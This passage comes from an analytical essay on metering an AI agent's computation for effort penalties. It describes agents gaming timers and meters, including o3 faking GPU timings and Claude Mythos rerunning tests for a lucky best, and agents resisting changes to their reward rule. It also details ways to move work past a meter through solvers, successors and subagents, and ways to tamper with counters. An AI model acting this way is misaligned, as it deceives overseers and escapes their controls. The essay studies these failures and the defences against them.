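The Commission must also adjust the higher threshold when technological developments require it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission seems to have made no revision by the end of July 2026, when Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave the lower threshold as 10^23. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, though Mayer Brown dates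 them to 2026.

### How Google counts the energy of a prompt

Companies face a similar choice when they report energy use. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity needed to answer a median text prompt in Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025, measured with both a narrow boundary, similar to those in earlier studies, and a wide one.

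| Component | Narrow boundary (watt-hours) | Wide boundary (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | Not included | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | Not included | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | Not included | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The boundary explains only part of this difference. The narrow figure also comes from the most efficient 10% of data centres, which is why the AI chips use 0.10 watt-hours in one column and 0.14 in the other. Across all the data centres, widening the boundary raises the figure from 0.14 to 0.24, a factor of about 1.7.

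Even the wide boundary excludes model training, the networks outside Google and the user's own device. Elsworth and colleagues exclude the networks and devices because Google doesn't control them. That makes sense for a company trying to reduce its energy use, but the same criterion would exclude the remote solver from the haulage firm's count, because the firm doesn't control the solver's machine.

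We also can't convert these figures directly into operations. An idle machine uses electricity without doing any work for a prompt, so 0.02 of the 0.24 watt-hours correspond to no operations.

### What METR counts in an expenditure horizon

Counting in money makes it possible to add things that have no common unit of computation, such as the operator's ten minutes and the solver's 10^15 operations. In July 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, proposed one such measure, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and human experts would improve something by the same amount. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so people are usually the better investment above the horizon.

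METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. It spent up to $10,000 per run over five days. The cost included the model calls and the experiments that the agents ran on AI chips. In most runs, the experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost, so a boundary around the model calls alone would have understated it by a factor of roughly three to ten.

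METR counted only labour in the cost of human work. It concluded from interviews and an AI model's estimates that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The resulting horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had the highest, meaning that $3,300 spent on this agent achieved about the same improvement, roughly 1.3%, as $3,300 spent on people.

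Leaving out the experiments that people ran probably made little difference. The two contestants METR interviewed together set 25 records. Each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, which comes to roughly $240 to $320 per record. For six records, they reported an average of 24 hours of work each, which would cost $3,600 per record.

Leaving out background thinking may matter much more. One of the two estimated that he had spent a further 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, which would more than double the human cost if his other hours were typical. METR acknowledges that it probably underestimates human effort, and the horizon is sensitive to this. The horizon for Opus 4.8 is $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

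The agents' costs affect the horizon less than one might expect. An agent typically improves quickly at first and then almost stops. If it levels off at 1.3%, people can match it for about $3,300, whether the agent's work cost $500 or $2,000. METR doesn't count the cost of training the models.

### Whether a stipulated line is enough

A stipulated boundary works well for many purposes. If a company uses the same one every year, changes in the count are informative even if other boundaries would have been just as reasonable. Google's wide measure fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, and adding a constant amount for users' phones would not change the saving in its data centres. Elsworth and colleagues also published each component separately, so a reader can subtract idle machines and overhead to get 0.20 watt-hours.

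A line can also be useful when it is wrong in some cases, if someone can correct the mistakes. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training falls below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it lacks the relevant capabilities. The haulage firm could likewise choose a boundary for billing and settle disputes with the solver's owner case by case.

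These arguments are weaker when the party whose computation is being counted can adapt to where the boundary is drawn. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes the general problem as Goodhart pressure, the tendency of an imperfect measure to become less reliable the harder someone optimizes for it. It warns that agents trained to achieve results may learn to exploit gaps in a runtime's checks.

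In the speedrun METR used for its test, the clock stops when the small model's prediction error reaches a fixed target. Some agents saved time by stopping at the first check that met the target, or by freezing part of the model when it was close to the target. These tricks satisfied the rule, but they depended so closely on the exact target that the contest's maintainer would have rejected them. He judged that about 60% of the improvement from Opus 4.8 was acceptable, and about 50% of that from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The fixed target was an adequate stopping point only because a person reviewed how the agents had reached it.

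The Commission's line also gives developers close to 10^25 operations a reason to put more computation into a parent model and less into a new one, because this can lower the new model's count. The Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, but it would first have to notice that developers were doing this. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a publication of the Commission's research centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying training runs, including those that developers have not declared.

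An agent with an effort penalty could respond much faster than a developer. Even if the haulage firm adds the solver to the list of what counts, the planner may find another service that is not on it.

The firm could instead combine a general rule with a list of examples, as the Commission's guidelines do. A rule to count every operation that contributes to finding the route would cover a new service even if it wasn't yet on the list. Someone would still have to judge which operations contribute, and the firm could apply the rule only to computation it knew about.

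## Checking whether the agent can move computation past the boundary

The haulage firm could log every operation inside the boundary it draws and still miss most of the route planner's search. An effort penalty gives the planner an incentive to have that search done outside the boundary, and the count of operations inside will still be accurate.

### Ways to get thinking done elsewhere

The simplest way for the planner to move computation past the boundary is to call the remote solver, but it could also build a successor. Suppose it uses 10^13 operations to write a better route-finding program, rents a machine to run it, and from then on only sends the program each day's delivery list. The new program might use 10^17 operations a day while the planner's own count falls almost to zero.

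The agent could set up a search process that contains nothing we would call a planner. For example, it could instruct the drivers' navigation devices to make one small random change to the route each day and keep the change if the journey was shorter. After a few months the routes might be very good, although the lorries would have done the searching by driving the different routes, and the devices would have done little more than compare journey times.

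Finally, the planner could ask people. If each message takes 10^9 operations, the planner can use 10^12 operations to send its problem to a thousand freelancers and offer a prize for the shortest route.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar risk inside an embedded agent, which must either reason without creating intelligent subsystems or keep them weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals. A subsystem on the planner's own machine is less of a problem for metering than a successor elsewhere, because the meter still counts the subsystem's operations.

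### A requirement that covers helpers

Under the mild optimization entry in GreaterWrong's wiki, which comes from the AI alignment site Arbital, building a second AI that optimizes hard must not count as mild. Most of these routes would break that requirement. The entry compares an agent that does this to a very capable person who gets lazy and builds an AI because that is easier than doing the work. Building a helper that is equally mild could be acceptable.

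The requirement also covers daemons, the entry's term for optimizing processes that arise inside the agent or in its surroundings. If an agent deliberately creates a daemon, the daemon's optimizing should count towards the agent's total, which would include any optimizing done by the navigation devices.

An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold doesn't meet this requirement. It would accept a plan to build another agent like itself, but it would also accept a plan to build a maximizer, since both pass the threshold. In the entry's terms, such an agent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

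It is hard to say what the requirement should cover. A thermostat pushes one part of the world towards a particular temperature, so building one adds a little optimization. Counting thermostats would mean that even installing heating counts against the agent, but excluding them would let an agent assemble a great deal of optimizing machinery without it being counted, as long as the agent never built a complete second agent.

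The entry offers no measure that meets the requirement. It says progress is likely to come mainly from theory, because both problems seemed hard to produce in the learning algorithms of the time. This is out of date for delegation, since language-model agents now routinely start subordinate agents, and engineers can test whether a penalty makes them delegate more.

### What cheaper search does to a mild agent

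The ticket machine in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, where each ticket stands for a candidate plan, lets us calculate how much delegation matters. The agent accepts the first plan worth at least 1 − √(2c), where c is now the penalty for examining each plan. It only needs to look one draw ahead, because the best plan so far never gets worse, so if another draw isn't worth the penalty now, it won't be later. Each draw passes the threshold with probability √(2c), so the search takes 1/√(2c) draws on average. Now suppose delegation cuts the penalty per plan a thousandfold, as calling the solver does for the route planner.

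| | Agent searches by itself | Agent delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Cost charged per plan | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| Threshold for accepting a plan | 0.80 | 0.994 |
| Plans examined, on average | 5 | 158 |
| Total cost charged, on average | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Total cost if every plan were charged at 0.02 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

The total counted against the agent falls by a factor of about 32, while the amount of search rises by the same factor. At the full rate, the penalty for this search would be more than three times the value of the best possible plan, so the agent would never search that much.

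The model also has a loophole, because its penalty covers the search for a plan but not the computation used to execute it. The plan "do whatever the solver recommends" takes almost no search to find, and the solver's work counts as execution. Kinniment expects that a real penalty would have to cover both, because deciding and doing are hard to separate in practice. That penalty would also favour plans that take little computation to execute, which the designers may not want. It would still leave out the solver's computation unless the meter counted it.

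Kinniment points out that a good penalty might lead an agent to switch itself off once further computation is no longer worth the penalty. The firm would welcome this if the job were finished. But a planner that has just launched a successor also has nothing left to compute, and its meter would show the same reading.

### Whether a poor penalty can protect itself

Kinniment argues that a penalty on computation might be useful even if it misses delegated computation. Before the agent has delegated anything, the penalty applies to all of its thinking, so it takes the first plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If there are many good-enough plans and few of them involve delegation, it will probably choose one that doesn't.

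As an invented example, suppose one plan in 100 is a way to delegate and always passes the threshold, while the values of the other 99 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.80, about 20 of those 99 also pass, so the first acceptable plan is a way to delegate only about 5% of the time. The next table repeats this calculation for lower costs, keeping the thresholds from the original model.

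| Cost charged per plan | Threshold | Chance that the agent delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 0.002 | 0.94 | 14% |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 34% |
| 0.00002 | 0.994 | 62% |

The table also shows how the protection can collapse. If the agent finds a partial escape that cuts the counted computation for its thinking to a tenth, its threshold rises and it becomes nearly three times as likely to delegate again at the next decision. Kinniment warns that such feedback could cause a sudden switch from mild behaviour to maximizing.

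The risk that the penalty fails also grows with the number of steps. If the chance of a complete escape is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one escape in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After an escape, nothing makes the agent mild again. Keeping the total risk to 1% over 100 steps would require a chance of about 0.01% per step. Kinniment concludes that the approach would need a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps, or some additional technique.

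I think most engineers would say a bigger problem is that the agent in this argument comes across delegation by luck. The route planner already knows how to call the solver, so it can compare that option with the others. Even an agent that had to search for a way to delegate might keep searching until it found one. Suppose it values delegation at 5, because being able to think with less computation would also help with about twenty later tasks. Then each draw has an expected gain of at least 0.01 × (5 − 1) = 0.04, twice the 0.02 deducted for making it, and the agent should reject every ordinary plan until it finds a way to delegate. The self-protection argument is therefore most plausible for an agent that doesn't look far ahead and doesn't know its options well.

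A commenter on the post raised much the same worry. An agent that wants to think efficiently doesn't necessarily want the agents it creates to think efficiently, so it might build a copy of itself without the constraint. The commenter thought it would be hard to make the agent care about every agent it helps to create, and that this might limit what it could do, though it could perhaps be done safely. Kinniment answered that this was the point of the post. Computation was only an example of a crude measure, and the hope was that even a crude measure would make the agent mild enough to leave the measure alone. That reply doesn't cover an agent that sees the loophole immediately.

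### Helpers that the agent does not control

Another commenter suggested penalizing the use of negentropy, roughly the physical capacity to do useful work, because this would put a real bound on the system. But *Tackling the subagent problem*, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, lists a limit on negentropy among the restrictions an AI can evade by creating a subagent, another agent that serves its goal. The limit applies to the AI, but the subagent uses its own supply of negentropy.

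Armstrong studied this kind of evasion in most detail for impact penalties, which are meant to stop an agent from changing the world too much or gaining too much power. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation, measures an agent's power by how well it could achieve various other goals.

In the main example from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), a robot on a grid earns a reward when a robot reaches a blue button, and the reward shrinks by a factor γ for every turn this takes. A red button is 8 turns from the robot's starting point. The robot receives a penalty whenever it could reach the red button in fewer than 8 turns, whether or not it intends to.

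A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. If the penalty is large, the robot takes a winding route of 28 turns instead. But it can also build a second robot from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor, which takes 9 turns. The penalty stays at zero even when the second robot is beside the red button, because the formula depends on how quickly the first robot could get there, and the first robot hasn't moved. Building the second robot gives a higher reward if it takes fewer than 19 turns. If it takes 5 turns and γ is 0.95, the reward is 0.95^14, or about 0.49, compared with 0.95^28, or about 0.24, for the winding route.

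This works only if the first robot gives up control. If the second robot would obey a shouted order, the first robot could get the red button pressed in a single turn, and the penalty would apply. So the penalty rewards the first robot for making its helper independent, which is the opposite of what its designers would want. The route planner has the same incentive to hand the solver over to its scheduling script.

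Some impact penalties compare each action with doing nothing for that one turn. In Armstrong's *Appendix*, an earlier post, a robot facing such a penalty builds a helper and then does nothing forever, so it incurs no further penalty. Similarly, a compute meter on an idle planner reads zero no matter how much computation the planner's successor does.

The obvious fix is to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but that requires knowing what counts as a helper. The first robot could roll a boulder down the corridor instead. It makes little sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south, and a helper with a fixed program can't decide to turn either. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong calls identifying subagents in general an unsolved problem and suspects it is unsolvable.

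Banning helpers wouldn't be enough either. If the robot could stop itself from ever turning, it could walk down the short corridor without becoming any more able to reach the red button. Armstrong concludes that an agent can evade any penalty based on its possible future actions by restricting those actions.

The penalty still has some effect. In the red-button example, the second robot still can't press the red button without causing a penalty, because the first robot could then achieve the penalized goal by waiting. Armstrong also found that helpers let an agent become stronger than a penalty allows, but not weaker. Unfortunately, getting stronger is the case that matters for an effort limit.

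### Charging for what helpers do

If the firm counted everything the planner sets in motion, including human thought, as the planner's computation, none of the four routes would lower the total. But the planner would then have a reason to avoid asking the operator whether a bridge can bear the lorry's weight, and to deliver its lorry routes too late for anyone to think about them. A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed a similar effect in impact penalties. One way of closing the loophole gives the agent an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at the goal the penalty measures, because the formula treats people and subagents the same way.

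If the firm exempted people in general, the planner could turn to its thousand freelancers. The firm would probably do better to exempt the operator by name and limit the number of questions. That is a decision about the firm's staff and doesn't follow from any theory of agents.

The same commenter thought that robust penalties would need detailed knowledge of the environment. For example, if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, people decide who is responsible using a complex set of rules that take into account Carl's age and much else. Another participant replied that responsibility is a distraction when measuring impact, and that simple measures already scale to complex environments. That may be right for impact, which we can measure by how much the world or the agent's power has changed, but an effort penalty requires knowing whose operations to count.

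A narrower rule would require every successor to carry the same penalty. That fits the wiki entry, which allows mild helpers, but it isn't enough if each successor is penalized only for its own computation. Suppose the planner starts 1,000 copies, each of which examines about five plans and stops at the first one worth at least 0.80. Each copy is mild, but together they examine about 5,000 plans, and the best of the 1,000 they choose will be worth about 0.9998 on average. The copies would have to share one running total, like the spending ledger Microsoft introduced for its agents.

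Armstrong also mentions restricting an AI's outputs to a fixed set, so that it cannot create a subagent. The firm could let the planner output only a route in a standard format, which would stop it sending requests, programs or messages. The planner could still try out small changes on the lorries, but it would have to compare the journey times itself, and the meter would count that computation. This is the easiest of these remedies to enforce, but the firm would lose the solver and the operator's knowledge, even for jobs where it would have been willing to pay for them.

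Armstrong also explores recognizing a subagent by the information it processes. In the example, an AI wants a paperclip that is behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door seals the rest. The AI is about to go to sleep, and a loudspeaker will announce the right door soon after. The AI can program a simple robot to open a door at random, which works 1% of the time, or to listen to the announcement and open that door, which works every time. Adding guards that the robot has to outwit would make the task harder and reveal more about the robot's abilities.

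This idea grades helpers by what they achieve. It could distinguish the solver from a program that returns random routes, but not a long search from a table of stored answers, and listening to an announcement takes very little computation anyway. Armstrong thought the idea would probably fail without something more. His general warning applies to every rule in this group, because any imperfect definition of a subagent gives the AI a reason to build something that falls just outside it.

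### Choosing among good plans at random

Instead of penalizing delegation, designers could make the agent unlikely to choose it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces the quantilizer, designed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans a person might come up with, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each one. It ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 1%.

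A plan's probability can therefore rise by a factor of at most 100. Suppose a human planner would build a powerful new optimizer once in a million jobs. If that plan had the highest expected utility, a maximizer would choose it every time, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would choose it at most once in 10,000 jobs. By the same reasoning, the expected harm from the quantilizer's choices is at most 100 times that of the base distribution, or 10 times if it picks from the top 10%.

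GreaterWrong's entry presents quantilizers as an advance on agents that accept anything above a threshold, because building a maximizer may be an excellent way to pass a threshold but isn't especially useful for picking at random from the top 1% of ordinary plans. The quantilizer's guarantee also doesn't require anyone to draw a boundary around the agent, because it limits which plans the agent chooses, not how much anything computes.

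However, a quantilizer protects only against plans that are rare in the base distribution, and calling a remote solver is normal for a haulage firm. If people call the solver for half of all jobs and it returns better routes, every plan in the top 1% may use it, in which case the quantilizer will call it every time. So a quantilizer could help stop an agent from moving computation past the boundary in unusual ways, such as building a successor, but not in ordinary ways, such as calling a solver.

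Small risks also add up here. If each job has a 1 in 10,000 chance of building the optimizer, the chance of building it at least once in 10,000 jobs is again about 63%. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the result depends heavily on the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy distribution would come from. They add that shrinking the top fraction will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. They also doubt that quantilization would carry over to an agent's successors. This doubt is compatible with the wiki entry's more favourable view, because an agent with no special reason to build a maximizer may also have no special reason to build another quantilizer. A commenter on a Forethought newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer at all is an open problem.

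### Asking which computations the world runs

All of these remedies start with an agent and then add other computation to its total. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start with the whole physical world and ask which computations it runs. Their theory has no boundary between agent and environment.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates the idea with 7 × 9. If the complete history of the world were compatible with more than one answer, say 16 and 42, then nothing in it could have depended on the answer. Nobody would have typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. If the history is compatible with only one answer, the world has run the computation.

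The theory represents this with two sets, Γ and Φ. Each member of Γ assigns a result to every program under consideration, and each member of Φ is a possible physical world. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the programs' results and the physical world. The bridge transform turns this belief into a belief about which computations the world runs. An agent can then locate itself by asking on which inputs the world runs the agent's source code.

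Kosoy and Appel use infra-Bayesianism because ordinary probabilities don't work for this. With ordinary probabilities, an agent certain that 2 + 2 = 4 would find no history compatible with any other answer, and would conclude that the world is always computing the sum. In infra-Bayesianism, a belief is a set of probability distributions with no weights for how likely each one is. The agent chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the set.

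Suppose the planner's objective penalized a large search for tomorrow's route wherever in the world it ran. Sending the search to the solver would not avoid the penalty, because this theory treats a computation the same whether it runs on a metered machine, on a remote one or in somebody's brain. The planner could still use rough methods. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes how an agent that wants to avoid running a computation in full can use heuristics to narrow down the result, and an effort penalty is meant to encourage much the same thing.

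An effort penalty is a preference for less computation, which the original theory couldn't express. Its monotonicity principle required that an agent's loss never increase when the world runs more computations. For example, an agent that cared only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room had to rate a world with both at least as highly as a world with only one. The principle also meant that the destruction of the universe was always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world could never make things worse.

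Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and about a year after publication reported little progress on its open problems but no new ones. The 2025 work removes the requirement that an agent never prefer that a computation not run. It does so by starting only from the possibilities that involve no more computation than necessary, whereas the original bridge transform always left open the possibility that the world runs more computations than its physics implies, up to all of them.

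This lets us state an effort penalty without drawing a boundary, but it doesn't give us the count. A 7-by-9 grid of tiles settles the answer to 7 × 9 without anyone multiplying, so knowing that the world has run a computation doesn't tell us how many operations it took. We could count each intermediate step of a search as a separate computation, but then someone has to list which steps belong to a search for routes. That list might omit the steps of a successor that used an unfamiliar algorithm, and it might well include the operator's thoughts about the roads, since the theory treats brains and machines alike.

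The definitions also apply to finite sets of possible worlds, each a complete history of everything that exists. The haulage firm, however, has only the logs of the machines it knows about.

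## Protecting the compute meter from the agent it measures

Even with a sensible boundary, the route planner could falsify the count that the haulage firm gets. The operations performed inside the boundary should determine the meter's reading, and the reading should determine the penalty that enters the planner's choice of plan, but either link can fail.

### How each link can fail

A meter can miscount computation even when nothing interferes with it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores AI agents on making programs faster, timed 32 unchanged programs. Their measured speeds ranged from 0.923 to 1.017 times the baseline, so a reading that is a few percent too low is weak evidence of tampering. The planner could also deliberately make the count wrong by overwriting the counter or pausing it during a search.

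The link between the reading and the penalty fails if the planner can edit λ, the penalty per operation. It can also fail if the rule for converting readings into a penalty is badly chosen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more tests of identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. The timer may have worked properly. But if an effort penalty used the lowest of several readings, the planner would have a reason to repeat its search many times, because the extra computation could lower its penalty.

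### A diagram of the planner's incentive

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to interfere with its own reward. These diagrams are causal graphs that mark the agent's decisions and utilities. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. The variable it changes must therefore lie on a directed path from one of its decisions to its utility.

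The planner's diagram has four such paths:

- plan → route → utility
- plan → operations → reading → utility
- plan → reading → utility
- plan → penalty rate → utility

The firm wants the planner to respond to the first two paths. The third path exists if the planner can write to the counter, and the fourth if it can edit λ. Everitt and colleagues would classify overwriting the counter as input tampering, because it gives the reward function false information. Editing λ is reward function tampering, because it changes the function itself.

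Suppose a quick local search uses 10^14 operations and finds a route worth 0.9, while a full search uses 10^15 and finds one worth 1. If the penalty per operation, λ, is 2 × 10^−16, the quick search scores 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88 and the full search scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. A planner that doesn't tamper with the counter chooses the quick search, the mild behaviour the penalty is meant to produce. But if the planner can do the full search and then set the counter to 10^12, it scores 0.9998.

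*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that an agent can never gain by changing a variable that has no directed path to the utility in these diagrams. A path shows only that the agent might gain. For example, the planner may have permission to write to a counter but gain nothing by doing so, because the counter resets itself before anyone reads it.

The arrows also have to represent real causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives pairs of diagrams that imply the same probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, although only one of each pair shows the incentives correctly. An engineer could likewise draw the wrong diagram from the planner's records. As long as nobody tampers with the counter, its reading equals the number of operations, so the records fit a diagram in which the utility depends directly on the operations. An engineer who used that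 diagram would wrongly conclude that the planner has nothing to gain from tampering.

### Judging plans by predicted operations

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a program able to rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function, should evaluate every future it considers with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. A planner that works this way gains nothing by setting λ to zero, because it still penalizes later operations using the current λ.

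This doesn't protect the counter, since today's rule still uses its reading. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine it with Bill Hibbard's proposal that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world and not directly on what it observes. The planner would estimate how many operations each plan involves and penalize the plan accordingly. Overwriting the counter would not reduce this penalty, because it would change only the reading the planner expects, not the number of operations it expects to perform.

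In the redrawn diagram, the planner's utility depends on the route, the predicted operations and the current penalty rate. The planner can still change the meter reading and the future penalty rate, but no arrow runs from either one to its utility.

| Plan | Score using the reading | Score using predicted operations and the present rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quick search | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Full search | 0.80 | 0.80 |
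| Full search, then overwrite the counter | 0.9998 | 0.80 |
| Set λ to zero, then full search | 1 | 0.80 |
| Call the remote solver | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

The redesign removes the benefit of both kinds of tampering, and the planner again prefers the quick search to a full search of its own. The redesign does not change the last row, because the planner predicts only operations on the metered machine, so someone still has to specify whose operations it should predict.

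The prediction also needs protection. If the planner learned to predict operations only from past counter readings, it would be predicting readings instead, and it could learn that overwriting the counter lowers them. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent's beliefs can be expected to track the task only if some possible observations reveal how the task is going. The planner must therefore sometimes get evidence about its operations from something other than the counter. The reward function must also interpret the planner's beliefs correctly. If an update to the planner's model changed how it represents a large search, an unchanged reward function might score that search as a small one.

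Current agents may not predict their own computation well enough for this. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate, at each step of a task, upper and lower bounds on the budget they still needed. The correlation between an agent's strength and the quality of its estimates was only about 0.35. The paper also found that training can improve the estimates.

### Letting the firm change the rule

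An agent that judges plans by its present rule may resist a change to that rule. Suppose the firm intends to raise λ tenfold. The quick search would then score 0.70, so the planner would switch to reusing an old route worth 0.75, which takes almost no computation. The quick search scores 0.88 under today's rule, so the switch is a loss by that rule, and a planner that foresees it has a reason to prevent the increase.

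Everitt and colleagues call such an agent TI-considering because it accounts for time-inconsistency between its present and future choices. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present rule would govern all its future actions, so it has no reason to cause or prevent changes to that rule. Everitt and colleagues compare the two in a small grid world where an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but visiting the user corrects the mistake. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent collects diamonds as intended. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes its settings to reward rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

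A drawback of the TI-ignoring design is that the agent also has no reason to protect its rule from accidents. Both designs rely on assumptions that could fail for the planner. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the solver's owner could see λ and offered discounts to programs with a high penalty, the planner might want to raise λ to get one.

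In another group of designs, the agent tries to learn the rule its user intends. It might treat the firm's instructions as evidence about the right penalty, or work out what the firm would have chosen if the planner had followed a harmless fixed policy. Neither planner could gain by lowering its own λ. But both would have a reason to seek more information, possibly by pestering the operator, and either might ignore a genuine correction. For example, a planner that treated instructions as evidence could wrongly judge a correction uninformative.

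These results all assume that the agent has well-defined action and observation channels, which embedded agents don't automatically have. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a standard description of an agent and its environment isn't enough to identify tampering. The description must also specify which part of the environment is the reward function and how the agent is supposed to treat it. So whether the planner has tampered with its meter depends on what we decide to count as the meter.

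### Interference with timers

The closest evidence on how AI systems treat such a meter comes from tests that score agents on the speed of programs they write. In these tests, the timer's reading affects the agent's score much as the compute meter's reading affects the planner's. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast GPU program. The program returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and it stopped that software from measuring the real running time.

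METR found some form of cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from a second set. In the second set, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which may have made cheating easier or prompted o3 to try it.

Telling o3 not to cheat had little effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from METR, which ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts. The model planned to cheat in 16 runs (80%) with the original prompt, 14 (70%) when asked not to "reward hack", and 19 (95%) when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. Human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. On rare occasions, people also failed to start their clocks on time.

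Several later studies report how often this happens.

- *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a system to write fast GPU programs. Many of its programs did their work in a part of the GPU's schedule that the timer didn't cover, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times.
- Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, had agents at NVIDIA speed up 235 pieces of AI software.
- *InferenceBench* (2026) gave 15 agent configurations two hours each to make a language model answer faster. One agent's server reported 118 million tokens per second because the agent had subverted the measurement.
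- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models longer tasks such as processing data and improving a program's performance, with shortcuts available.
- *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) examined GPU programs that still appeared faster than the baseline after stricter tests.

| Study | Share with exploits | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| *CUDA-L1* | 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) | Work hidden from the timer |
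| Lin and colleagues | 589 submissions (14.5%) | All exploits, including 134 that replaced timing functions and 100 that hid work from the timer |
| *InferenceBench* | 11 of 180 runs (6.1%) | All violations found by an AI judge |
| Thaman | 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model | Six kinds of exploit, most of them unrelated to timers |
| *KernelBench-Verified* | 6 of 453 programs (1.3%) | Exploits that survived the stricter tests |

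The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions. In the NVIDIA study, for example, the most common exploit was calculating with less precision than the task required, which doesn't involve the timer.

These studies also mix meter tampering, such as replacing a timing function, with boundary shifts, such as doing the work where the timer doesn't measure it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model. It made a boundary shift by moving the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timed section only had to look up the result. A tamper-proof timer would have given the same reading. To fix its own version of the problem, *CUDA-L1* recommends waiting for all the GPU's work to finish before stopping the clock, which extends the timer's boundary.

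A falsified measurement can be wrong by a large factor. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR estimates how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

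It isn't clear that this gets worse as AI systems improve. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that cheating on GPU programs declined along a series of agents produced by repeatedly rewriting the software around a model. The selection process didn't measure cheating, and the study couldn't identify which rewrites caused the decline.

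The main weakness of this evidence, when applied to an effort penalty, is that the timers measured programs the agents had written, not the agents' own thinking. An agent might treat a meter of its own computation differently. But in both cases a lower reading improves the agent's score, and some agents clearly exploit this when they can reach the measuring software.

### Keeping the meter out of reach

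Engineers can make a meter harder to tamper with. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer in a separate process that the measured program can't access. *CANN Bench* (2026) protects the timing software while a program runs and rejects the result if the measurement is no longer trustworthy. The NVIDIA researchers check that nobody has replaced the critical timing functions, and they have a person review any program they intend to adopt as a new standard.

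Such measures can work well. Thaman found that simple changes, such as removing access to files the agents didn't need, cut the exploit rate by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without making the agents less successful at their tasks. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones.

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences, so they prefer to remove the incentive to tamper. For now, though, engineers can apply isolation to any agent, whereas judging plans by predicted operations requires control over how the agent chooses its plans.

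### A limit enforced from outside

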